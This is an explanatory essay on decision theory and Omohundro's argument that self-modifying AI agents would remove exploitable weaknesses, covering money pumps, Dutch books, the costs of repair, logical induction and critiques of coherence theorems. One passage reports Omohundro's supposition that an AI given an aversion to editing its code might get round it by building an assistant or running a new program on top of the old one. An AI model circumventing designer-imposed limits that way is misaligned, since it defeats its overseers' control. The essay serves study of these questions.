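# Would a self-modifying agent remove its own exploitable weaknesses?

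## What it means to be exploitable

In decision theory, an agent is exploitable if some series of choices, each acceptable to it at the time, would leave it with a sure loss. An agent is anything that chooses between options based on what it wants and believes, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Philosophers have used exploitability since the 1920s to test whether preferences and beliefs are rational. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improvement drives AI systems toward the model of rational choice that the mathematician John von Neumann helped to found in the 1940s, because a system that can rewrite its own program has reason to remove every exploitable weakness it can find. Natural selection, he argued, removes only the weaknesses that circumstances expose.

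### Preferences, credences and utility

An agent prefers A to B when it finds A more desirable or, on a reading popular among economists, when it would choose A over B. The usual notation is A ≻ B for strict preference, A ~ B for indifference, and A ≽ B for "at least as good as", which covers both. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that represents how desirable the agent finds an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the option will lead to that outcome.

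An expected utility maximiser always chooses as if it had multiplied the utility of each possible outcome by its credence in that outcome, added up the results for each option, and taken the option with the highest total. For example, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow might be offered a ticket that costs 0.50 and pays 1.00 if it rains. If the agent cares only about money, buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × (−0.50) = 0.10. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the agent buys. But if the 0.50 is its bus fare home, losing it might be twice as bad as winning the same sum is good. With utilities of 1 for the win and −2 for the loss, buying has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so the agent declines, even though the odds and the sums are the same.

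Frank Ramsey in 1926, then von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to derive an agent's utilities from its willingness to gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities. If the traveller is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, so we can't use these numbers to compare how much two travellers enjoy Bangkok.

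### The four axioms

The method works only if the agent's preferences are coherent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires them to meet four conditions, called axioms. In the table, pA + (1−p)C is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two options, if only as equally good. | For all A and B: A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
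| Transitivity | Rankings carry over along a chain. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that its probability ceases to matter. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p and q: pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves a preference as it was. | If A ≻ B, then for all C and p: pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C |

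Each of these axioms has critics. Completeness requires the agent to have a view on, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. An agent satisfies this axiom automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, since it has to choose something. But if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, the agent may have no such judgement. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would never accept any chance of death in return for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, though, that the same people would cross a street, and so accept a small chance of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

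In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a puzzle that challenges independence. In one version there are a hundred numbered tickets. The agent first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. It then chooses between a lottery that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first case and the larger prize in the second. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies the reverse. Many of those who choose this way still see nothing wrong with it after being shown the arithmetic.

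In their representation theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function u. The proof follows the holiday example. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For every outcome in between, continuity guarantees that the agent finds it exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence allows us to replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the agent can rank all lotteries in one order.

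In this version the probabilities are given, as on a roulette wheel. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to cases like the weather or a horse race, where the agent has only its own beliefs about how likely each outcome is. From a longer list of axioms, he derived both a utility function and a probability function. Both theorems concern the pattern of an agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy their axioms without storing utilities or multiplying them by probabilities.

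If an agent violates an axiom, no utility function of the right kind can represent its preferences. The theorems also don't address whether this harms the agent, and nothing has yet shown that it does.

### Vulnerabilities and the money pump

Omohundro conceded that it is hard to argue that an AI system which developed in some complicated way will obey a list of axioms. He thought it was a much stronger argument to show that disobeying them leaves the system worse off, so he recast the theory in terms of what he called vulnerabilities. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from a lecture in September 2007, defines a vulnerability as "something that burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". The resources are space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work. The phrase "from your perspective" makes the definition depend on what the agent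 wants. A collector who spends a fortune on stamps has no vulnerability on that account, because the collector wanted the stamps.

Omohundro's standard example is an agent with circular preferences. It prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose that each trip uses 1 unit of resources (Omohundro gave no figure) and that each preference is strong enough to make the trip worthwhile. The agent starts in Palo Alto with 12 units.

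| Trip | Preference behind it | Units left on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto to San Francisco | San Francisco over Palo Alto | 11 |
| San Francisco to Berkeley | Berkeley over San Francisco | 10 |
| Berkeley to Palo Alto | Palo Alto over Berkeley | 9 |

Each trip was an improvement by the agent's own standards, but after three trips it is back where it started with 3 fewer units. Its preferences give it no reason to stop, so three more laps leave it with nothing. If it had stayed home, it would be in the same city with all 12 units. Its plan is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does at least as well in every case and better in some.

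The circle is a vulnerability only when the agent ranks the cities themselves, regardless of the time or where it has just been, and gets nothing from the journey. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a version with San Jose in place of Palo Alto to point out that someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose can sensibly keep travelling in a circle. That person wants to be in different places at different times.

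A trader can exploit an agent with circular preferences through a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The trader doesn't have to charge for every trade. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the agent swaps A for B and B for C for free, then pays a small sum to exchange C for A. Arbital's introductory essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses the example of a customer with circular preferences among three pizza toppings, who pays one cent each time around the circle and ends up with the original slice. Any of the six strict orderings of the toppings would stop the loss, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another, because it constrains only the structure of an agent's preferences, not what the agent should want.

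### A Dutch book

Beliefs can produce a sure loss too. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. The agent considers 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, since its expected gain is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × (−0.60) = 0. It considers 0.60 fair for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it stays dry, for the same reason. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets at that price, the agent pays 1.20 and gets back 1.00 whatever the weather, a sure loss of 0.20.

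| Weather | Paid for the two tickets | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| No rain | 1.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable given the agent's beliefs but together certain to lose. The agent is vulnerable because its two credences add up to 1.2, whereas the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1. If they had added up to 0.8, the bookmaker would instead have bought both tickets from the agent at 0.40 each, and the agent would have received 0.80 and owed 1.00. The loss grows in proportion to the stakes.

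According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), the agent is inconsistent because it treats the same deal in two ways. It accepts the bets one at a time but would refuse them if someone bundled them and stated the total price.

The general result is the Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out case by case. If the rates at which an agent will bet break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss to one side. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955. If the agent's rates follow the rules, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees it a loss. Without the converse, the theorem would give an agent no reason to follow the rules, since following them might leave it equally open to sure losses.

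Omohundro (2007) drew on both kinds of example in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* and summed up the theory as showing that any agent which fails to behave as if it maximised expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources for no benefit, whether at the roulette wheel or the horse races. Whether the theorems show that much is open to dispute. The two worked examples show only that circular preferences and badly matched credences can each lead to a sure loss.

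### Open to loss, and losing

The agent with the two credences of 0.6 is exploitable, but it is exploited only if somebody offers it both tickets, it buys them, and the bets pay out, leaving it with a loss of 0.20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books lists several reasons this may not happen. A clever bookmaker may never turn up, and if one does, the agent can decline to bet. The Dutch book may depend on a logical truth so complicated that the bookmaker does not know it. The bookmaker could even take the other side of every bet and hand the agent a sure gain, because the theorem guarantees that one side loses but does not specify which. To run a money pump, a trader must know about the agent's circular preferences, want to profit from them, and own the goods in question. For example, dealers who own none of three rare stamps cannot exploit a collector's circular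 preferences over them.

The driver who circles the Bay Area wastes fuel and time even though no opponent gains from it. Omohundro compared this to a dog chasing its tail. Inconsistent beliefs can cause a similar loss without a bookmaker. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.6 in a wet season and 0.6 in a dry one. The farmer might spend 0.6 of a day digging drains, which will save a day's work if the season is wet, and another 0.6 of a day laying pipes, which will save a day's work if it is dry. The farmer will then have spent 1.2 days to save one.

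Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used "exploited" for any loss of resources that brings no compensating benefit by the system's own values, which covers both the driver and the gambler. When choices arise from weather or geography, they come in no planned order, so a flaw that needs an unusual sequence may go a lifetime without causing a loss. But an adversary, as Omohundro said in the same talk, has an incentive to look for irrationalities and target them. It can arrange the sequence and repeat it until the agent has nothing left.

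Most of what people ordinarily call exploitation works by other means. Fraudsters give their victims false information, armies and robbers use or threaten force, and well-informed investors buy cheaply from ill-informed ones. Omohundro's usage is sometimes this broad, since he also described vulnerabilities as places where a system risks loss or death. Satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent against these kinds of exploitation. Suppose an agent has perfectly coherent credences, 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in a dry day, and pays 0.60 for a rain ticket from a seller who has seen the radar and knows that the day will be dry. The agent loses 0.60, three times what its incoherent counterpart lost to the Dutch book, but its preferences and beliefs have no structural flaw, and the ticket would have paid had it rained. The seller profited by knowing more about the weather, whereas the bookmaker who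 sold both tickets did not need to know anything about it.

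## The argument from foresight under uncertainty

If an agent with inconsistent credences knew for certain that it would never meet a bookmaker, it would have no reason to change them. Omohundro argued that an agent that does not know what it will meet, and that can rewrite its own program, has reason to remove weaknesses that no opponent has exploited yet and perhaps none ever will. He made the case in three talks in the autumn of 2007 and then in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

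### The bird and the car bumper

In the September talk, Omohundro recalled a male bird that, when he was younger, discovered its reflection in a car's shiny bumper. The bird took the reflection for a rival and flew at it to drive it out of its territory. A living rival might have given way, but the reflection met the bird head on every time, so the bird kept attacking for hours. It came back every day for a month and gained no territory or offspring.

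Attacking intruders is a useful disposition for a male bird in a wood, where anything that looks like another male is one. Its flaw is that the bird will also attack its own reflection, but this did no harm until someone parked a car nearby. Omohundro argued that if the species had lived among shiny bumpers for many generations, males that spent their days attacking them would have left fewer young than males that ignored them, and the flaw would have disappeared.

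The bird is a better example of a hidden weakness than of an incoherent agent. Nothing in the story suggests that its preferences were circular. It had a false belief, and a month of failure did not correct it. An agent that updated its beliefs on the evidence would soon have doubted that one more attack would drive the rival away, unless it had started out almost certain.

Omohundro used the story to illustrate why natural selection leaves unexposed weaknesses in place, and in March 2008 extended the point to markets, where competitors put pressure only on the behaviour they already profit from. A system that can inspect its own program could instead examine what would happen in situations that have never arisen, and remove the weakness before it causes any harm. Omohundro therefore expected AI systems to become rational much faster than animals have.

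### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory has vulnerabilities.
2. The agent can find its vulnerabilities and change itself.
3. It is unsure which situations it will meet.
4. A repair costs less than the loss the agent can expect if it leaves the vulnerability in place.
5. The agent prefers, by the standards it has now, to be repaired.

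If all of this holds for every vulnerability, the agent keeps repairing itself until it has none left, and then it behaves as an expected utility maximiser.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe in *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of well-known forecasts about AI, that the expected utility theorem does not itself imply that an agent will have any drive to become rational. They split Omohundro's thesis into a weak version, that an AI of some generic design could end up with the drives he described, and a strong version, that it very probably would. They found strong evidence for the weak version in his paper. The strong version holds only if the agent's abilities, its uncertainty and the resources needed for repair all favour repair in most of the designs that people might build.

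Philosophers dispute whether every violation of an axiom exposes an agent to loss, and an agent with inconsistent preferences may see no benefit in making them consistent. On the second point, Omohundro argued that the parts of an irrational system that judge consequences fairly well will try to make the rest more rational. The premises in the middle of the list can be tested without settling either question.

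In a talk at the Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend in November 2007, Omohundro defined a self-improving system as one with models of its own program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it reasons in. It can write new code, watch itself run that code and think through a change before making it. He argued that any AI that pursues goals would gain from becoming such a system, because improving itself makes all its later actions more effective. He doubted that designers could prevent this. An AI given an aversion to editing its own code, for example, might build an improved assistant, or run a new program on top of the old one and edit that instead.

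### What uncertainty adds

Suppose an agent has a weakness but does not know whether it will ever meet an exploiter. Meeting one would lose it 10,000 units of resources, and removing the weakness would use 50. If the agent assigns probability p to meeting an exploiter, its expected loss from keeping the weakness is p × 10,000 units. This is greater than 50 when p is greater than 0.5%, so above that probability the weakness is worth removing.

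| Chance of meeting an exploiter | Expected loss without repair | Cost of repair | Expected gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | +450 |

An agent that estimates a 1% chance that a weakness will be exploited will spend resources on repairing it, even though, if its estimate is right, 99 out of 100 agents in its position would never need the repair. Natural selection would have left those 99 unchanged.

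The arithmetic assumes that the agent can do it competently. An agent that weighs the 50 units against a 1% chance of losing 10,000 is already maximising expected utility when it decides about repairs, even if it doesn't do so elsewhere. So the model fits a mostly coherent agent with a few isolated faults, but it is much less clear that it fits one whose faults affect how it weighs losses and risks.

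An agent that is certain it will never meet an exploiter won't repair the weakness, and experience may not change its mind. Under Bayes' rule, an agent's new credence in a hypothesis is its old credence multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. If the old credence is zero, so is the new one. But suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.01% that an exploiter is nearby, then sees evidence that is a hundred times more likely if one is there than if not. Its credence rises to about 1%, which is enough to make the repair worthwhile.

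Omohundro told the Foresight audience that a system has only beliefs about the world and may discover that even its physics is mistaken. If it is planning for the long term, he argued, it has to take seriously some possibilities that it now considers very unlikely. He later set aside as "perverse" agents that are sure of the wrong physics, want to destroy themselves, or want to use up their resources, saying they have no bearing on practical technology.

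Narrower kinds of misplaced certainty are common in practical technology, though. In the Stanford talk, Omohundro described the loss of a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket, which blew up 40 seconds after launch in June 1996 because a 64-bit number in its flight software overflowed a 16-bit register. The software made no provision for a number that large, so it behaved like an agent that had given the possibility no weight. A self-modifying system that has ruled out some situation in the same way will not prepare for it.

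An agent also has more reason to repair a weakness if it will run for longer. Suppose that the chance of meeting an exploiter is 0.1% each year, that the exploiter would strike only once, and that the agent counts a loss next year as heavily as a loss today. Over one year the expected loss is 10, so the repair isn't worth 50. Over ten years the chance is about 1% and the expected loss is about 100, so the repair is worthwhile. Omohundro thought that the benefits of self-improvement could be enormous for an AI system because it might last indefinitely, but a program that will soon be switched off has much less to gain.

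### One repair for many weaknesses

Most possible weaknesses are individually very unlikely to matter, which seems to be a reason to doubt that an agent would remove them all. Suppose the agent has 200 weaknesses, each with a 0.1% chance of making it lose 10,000 units. The expected loss from each is 10 units, so no single repair that uses 50 units is worth making. Repairing all of them one by one would use 10,000 units to prevent an expected loss of 2,000. But if the agent repairs none of them and the risks are independent, it has an 18% chance of losing at least 10,000 units.

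A single repair that removed all 200 weaknesses would be worth making at any price below 2,000. At 1,500, for example, the agent would gain 500 on average. The agent does not need to know what the 200 weaknesses are, as long as the repair covers every weakness of that type.

Omohundro believed that such a repair exists for circular preferences. An agent can represent its preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and always prefer the outcome with the higher number. Omohundro claimed that this takes few resources compared with other ways of representing preferences and rules out circular ones. To keep circling the Bay Area, the driver would have to give each of the three cities a higher number than the last, which is impossible because the route returns to the city where it started.

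A utility function saves more work as the number of options grows. An agent that stores a separate preference for every pair among 100 options has 4,950 preferences to keep consistent. Any of the 161,700 possible sets of three options might form a circle, as might longer chains. With a utility function, the agent stores 100 numbers and has no circles to look for. The utility function would be well worth adopting if the agent only wanted to get rid of circular preferences.

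Even with a perfectly good utility function, the agent would be open to a Dutch book if it had credences of 0.6 in both rain and a dry day, so it would also need to repair its beliefs. A list of 100 numbers is manageable because it is short, but Omohundro's utility function covers possible futures, which no agent could list. The agent therefore needs a rule that generates a value for any future it considers. Omohundro also said that a fully rational agent must be able to rate situations in which its own concepts have changed. It might learn, for instance, that "green" was a poor concept and that it should have distinguished blue-green from yellow-green. If it valued green things, it would need to have settled in advance how much it values each of the two. He accepted that no real system is likely to manage this.

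Omohundro also described a case in which an agent would reasonably create gaps of its own. If storing the utility function took up much of a system's memory, the system might delete the parts it did not expect to use. He thought this unlikely, because a utility function should usually be small. The 2008 paper adds that the deletion would be risky, because a change in circumstances can make a remote possibility likely. But the agent would be making the same calculation as one that declines to spend 50 units to avoid an expected loss of 10.

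### Finding the weaknesses

Some of the best evidence that weaknesses are hard to find comes from Omohundro himself. He helped develop pSather, a programming language for parallel computers. Fifteen researchers and graduate students, all brilliant by his account, examined a simple passage of about 30 lines of its code over about six months before anyone noticed that a rare sequence of events would make it fail. Omohundro told the story to show that people should not be the ones to judge whether code is correct. A mind would be a very large program, and the story also shows how much effort even a very small one can take to check.

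Another obstacle is Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. Never accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose is one such property. An agent therefore can't rely on a universal test to find every vulnerability in every program.

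Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, so an agent could write a new program that it can prove correct instead of inspecting the old one. Omohundro researched software that takes an exact description of a task and generates code along with a proof that the code is correct. A system that rebuilt its decision-making around a utility function would be using the same approach. It would not have to find its old circular preferences, because the new design would rule them out. This makes the general repair more plausible than a search for individual faults, but only for faults that the agent can describe precisely enough to rule out in the design.

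The calculation should also include the search for the weakness. In the illustration, suppose the agent must first spend 30 units on a search that has a one in four chance of finding the weakness, and that repair still takes another 50. The search is then worthwhile only if the expected loss from the weakness is more than 170. At 170, repairing the weakness would save a net 120, and a one in four chance of saving 120 is worth the 30 spent on the search. The chance of meeting an exploiter would therefore have to be above 1.7%, more than three times the earlier threshold.

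The agent need not do all of this alone. The harm a weakness does tends to lead to its removal when someone stands to lose from the weakness, notices it, can remove it and would gain more than they lose by doing so. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has distinguished three sources from which pressure toward coherence could come: the agent itself, its makers and competition. The four conditions for removal can hold for one source and fail for another.

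Makers can have foresight too. A company can test its software in situations that no customer has met and fix the faults it finds, even if the software cannot examine itself. But the company will fix the faults that cost it money. If a shopping assistant can be talked into overspending at its maker's own shop, the maker has no financial reason to fix this weakness. Competition works even if nobody understands the weakness, since agents that lose resources have fewer of them, but it has no effect on weaknesses that never cause a loss. Omohundro's prediction that an agent would remove unexploited weaknesses holds only if at least one party can look ahead and would bear the loss.

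### What else the resources could do

Even a repair that uses few resources has an opportunity cost, which is the value of what the agent would otherwise have done with them. If the 50 units for the repair would have earned 150 in another use, its opportunity cost is 150, and the agent should make the repair only when the chance of meeting an exploiter is above 1.5%.

Omohundro's resource balance principle implies that a self-improving agent will usually stop making repairs before its last vulnerability is gone. He illustrated the principle with the design of a body, which has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the heart should be larger and the lungs smaller. The best design is the one at which extra space would do equal good in either. Omohundro applied the principle to every choice a system makes about its own program,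 so a rational system will stop making repairs once another unit of effort would do more good elsewhere.

Omohundro argued that an agent will stop deliberating at some point, because acting will have a higher expected utility than thinking further. This was his reply to the objection that the agent would have to think about whether to think, then about whether to think about that, and so on without end. He also cited a 2002 result by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who described an algorithm that spends nearly all its time running the best method it has found so far and the rest searching for a proof that another method is faster. On large enough instances of any well-defined problem, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method. An agent can therefore search for improvements and still spend most of its time on the task. Omohundro called the result impractical, and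 "large enough" may mean larger than any problem an agent will ever face.

A more serious difficulty is that full coherence may require more computation than any agent can perform. Suppose that at each of N steps an agent can receive one of S sensations and take one of A actions. Finding the best plan by considering every possible course of events takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. With two sensations and two actions, that is about 10 million operations for ten steps and about 6 × 10³¹ for fifty. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would take about two million years to complete the fifty-step calculation.

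Checking beliefs for coherence raises a similar problem. To find out whether its credences in 30 related statements leave it open to a Dutch book, an agent has to check whether they fit some assignment of probabilities to every combination of true and false statements. There are about a billion combinations for 30 statements and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Many special cases have shortcuts, but nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

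A defender of the argument can answer that an expected utility maximiser only has to behave as if it had done these sums. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues examined the ways theorists of the human mind have used this answer, and argued that none of them avoids the problem. Even if the agent does no sums, some process inside it has to produce the behaviour. If no feasible process could do so across all the situations the theory covers, the agent does not behave that way.

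Omohundro accepted in 2008 that fully rational behaviour would generally require too much computation. He wrote that real systems would approximate it and concentrate their computing power where it matters most. This prediction is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with the claim that self-improvement removes every vulnerability. An approximation has errors somewhere, and an agent that concentrates on the problems it expects will leave most of those errors in situations where it doesn't expect trouble.

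In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) reached a similarly mixed verdict on the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. He concluded that the argument fails, but in a way that is instructive for modelling such systems. Objections based on the effort of avoiding exploitation still allow a weaker claim, that a capable agent will avoid exploitation when it is likely and harmful enough to justify that effort. Such an agent might act like an expected utility maximiser in the situations it usually meets but very differently elsewhere.

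The repair may also go wrong. Omohundro himself called self-modification a very sensitive action, because a slight, unintended change to the system's goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Suppose a repair has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals, and the agent would consider this as bad as losing 200,000 units. That adds an expected loss of 200 units to the 50 the agent gives up to make the repair, so it should go ahead only if the chance of meeting an exploiter is above 2.5%.

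In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib turns this danger into an argument against self-improvement in general. He argues that an AI deciding whether to create a more capable version of itself has the same reasons to fear it that people have to fear AI systems more capable than themselves. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. The argument is strongest against a wholesale redesign. An agent that corrects two credences so that they add up to 1 does not create a successor it has reason to fear. But the general repairs that the argument from uncertainty relies on most are also the ones that change most of the agent at once.

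### Losses too small to matter

People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, and most are not ruined by it. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a model for AI. Partly rational people lose small amounts, but they do not generally keep handing money to someone who is blatantly exploiting the same weakness. An AI that could likewise limit its losses from exploitation to small amounts would be under little pressure to become fully rational.

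Suppose the agent in the illustration adopts a rule that it will stop trading with anyone who has taken 20 units from it. Its preferences are still circular, but an opponent can now take only 20 units from it instead of 10,000. Even if the agent were certain to meet one such opponent, it would be foolish to spend 50 units on a full repair. The agent can follow this crude rule without knowing which preferences are at fault, because it only has to notice that its resources are going down.

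The protection is weaker if there are many opponents, or one opponent using many names. A hundred of them could take 20 units each, for a total of 2,000, which is much more than the agent would lose by making the full repair. The agent could limit its total losses, but that would also cut off honest trades that had gone badly. Armstrong and colleagues agree that the case for an AI becoming more rational is strongest in a competitive environment, where someone is likely to exploit a theoretical weakness. They also suggest that some societies of agents might face the opposite pressure, because their members could all agree to give up some individual rationality to keep the group together.

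They add that an expected utility maximiser would find small avoidable losses intolerable, whereas an agent that is not yet rational has no reason to agree. This contrast is a little too sharp, because an expected utility maximiser also accepts a loss of 20 when avoiding it would mean losing 50. The two agents differ when avoiding it would mean losing only 5. The expected utility maximiser then accepts the smaller loss, while an agent that does not yet add up its gains and losses in that way may see no reason to.

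### The best design for a limited budget

Omohundro later tried to describe what self-improvement leads to when computing power is scarce. He imagined a fully rational designer who has to build an agent from a restricted class of simple machines. Each machine has an internal state, a fixed rule T that updates the state after each sensation, and a fixed rule A that selects an action for each state. The designer picks the permitted pair of rules with the highest expected utility, according to the designer's own utility function and beliefs about the environment. Omohundro called the resulting machine a rationally shaped system.

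If computing resources are extremely scarce, the best machine may be one that always does the same thing. In a row of squares with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right, an agent that moves left at every step, with no senses or memory, performs as well as any agent could. With more computing resources, the best machine responds to what it senses. With more still, it learns, for example by trying two levers until it is fairly sure which gives more reward and then keeping to that one. Machines that plan become worthwhile only with further resources, followed by machines that examine and redesign their own reasoning, and the fully rational agent comes last. Each addition of resources usually brings a smaller improvement than the one before. In a simple enough environment, the resources for a larger brain may therefore do more good elsewhere. Omohundro offered this as a reason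 why small-brained insects persist alongside large-brained mammals.

This is a good answer to the complaint that full rationality takes more resources than an agent has, because it replaces an impossible standard with the best the agent can do with those resources. But it also changes the argument's prediction to allow a rationally shaped system to have serious weaknesses as a result of good design. If somebody swaps the reward and the punishment at the ends of the row, the agent that always moves left will walk into the punishment every time. The designer may have known this and judged the swap too unlikely to justify giving the agent eyes.

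The definition also assumes a fully rational designer outside the machine. That is a fair idealisation of a careful engineer, but when an agent redesigns itself, the designer is part of what needs repair. If the agent misestimates the chance of meeting an exploiter, it will use its resources to fix the wrong weaknesses. Omohundro noted that a designer can be computationally simpler than the machine it designs, so a simple agent could in principle design a better one. The definition leaves open how reliably an incoherent agent would do so.

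### Opponents with limits of their own

Opponents have limited computing power too, so an agent may not need to remove a weakness that none of them could find. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute formalized this idea as logical induction. They studied beliefs about mathematics, where an agent with limited time can't be perfectly coherent. If a statement follows from others by a very long proof, an agent that hasn't found the proof may assign them incoherent credences.

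They treated the agent's credences as prices in a market. Each day the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each of a growing list of mathematical statements. A share is worth 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. Traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader's strategy can be computed in polynomial time, which means the calculation for day n takes no longer than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A separate process keeps publishing new proofs.

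A trader exploits this market if its potential winnings grow without limit while its potential losses stay below some fixed amount. These potential winnings and losses depend on the proofs published so far, since a proof rules out some of the ways the statements could turn out. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that there is an algorithm for setting prices that no trader of this type can exploit. Over time the prices approach a coherent set of probabilities, and they often settle at sensible values for a statement long before anyone has proved or refuted it.

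This standard is more lenient than the one behind the Dutch book theorem. It excludes traders whose calculations take too long, and it allows the rest to win money from the agent as long as their total winnings are limited. An agent that met it would never be fully coherent, but it would be safe from the kind of repeated loss that Armstrong and colleagues thought people mostly avoid.

The algorithm achieves this safety by simulating more and more of the possible traders and setting prices that prevent them from making unlimited profit. It therefore needs far more computing power than any opponent it guards against, and is much too slow to use. On any given day, its prices may still contain contradictions that an opponent with a longer proof could exploit for a sure profit.

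## What an agent must be like to avoid exploitation

Repairing every vulnerability would turn an agent into an expected utility maximiser only if every other kind of agent were open to a sure loss. For more than a decade, many writers on AI safety cited "coherence theorems" as proof that this condition holds. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined those theorems and argued that none of them proves it.

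### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect the axioms to expected utility, but neither is about sure losses. The Dutch book theorem is about sure losses, but it constrains only credences, so an agent with faultless credences could still have circular preferences that keep it driving in circles around the Bay Area.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns an agent that doesn't know its circumstances and follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each thing it might observe. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible circumstance and better in some. Under the theorem's conditions, no other policy dominates the agent's policy if and only if that policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. An agent that avoids dominated policies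 therefore behaves as if it had sensible credences. But the theorem applies only to an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without such preferences would lose anything.

Omohundro's derivation was meant to start from vulnerabilities alone, but Thornley found two gaps in it. First, Omohundro argued that an agent must avoid circular preferences, then treated its options as if they formed a single ranking from worst to best. But an agent can also avoid circular preferences by leaving some options unranked. Second, the derivation left out continuity.

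Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem that does derive a form of coherence from the absence of money pumps. His agent has a maximum price it would pay for each switch from one possible world to another. If no round trip earns a trader a profit, then an agent that would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, must demand payment to return to world 1. For example, if it would pay 2 for the first move and 3 for the second, but would return for nothing, a trader could collect 5 on every round trip.

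Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah had already noted that it also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch has compared every pair of worlds. The two agreed about the mathematics but not about whether anyone had made a serious mistake. Shah thought that English summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions. But completeness is an important assumption for a self-modifying agent, because if the agent loses nothing by leaving options unranked, the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to rank them.

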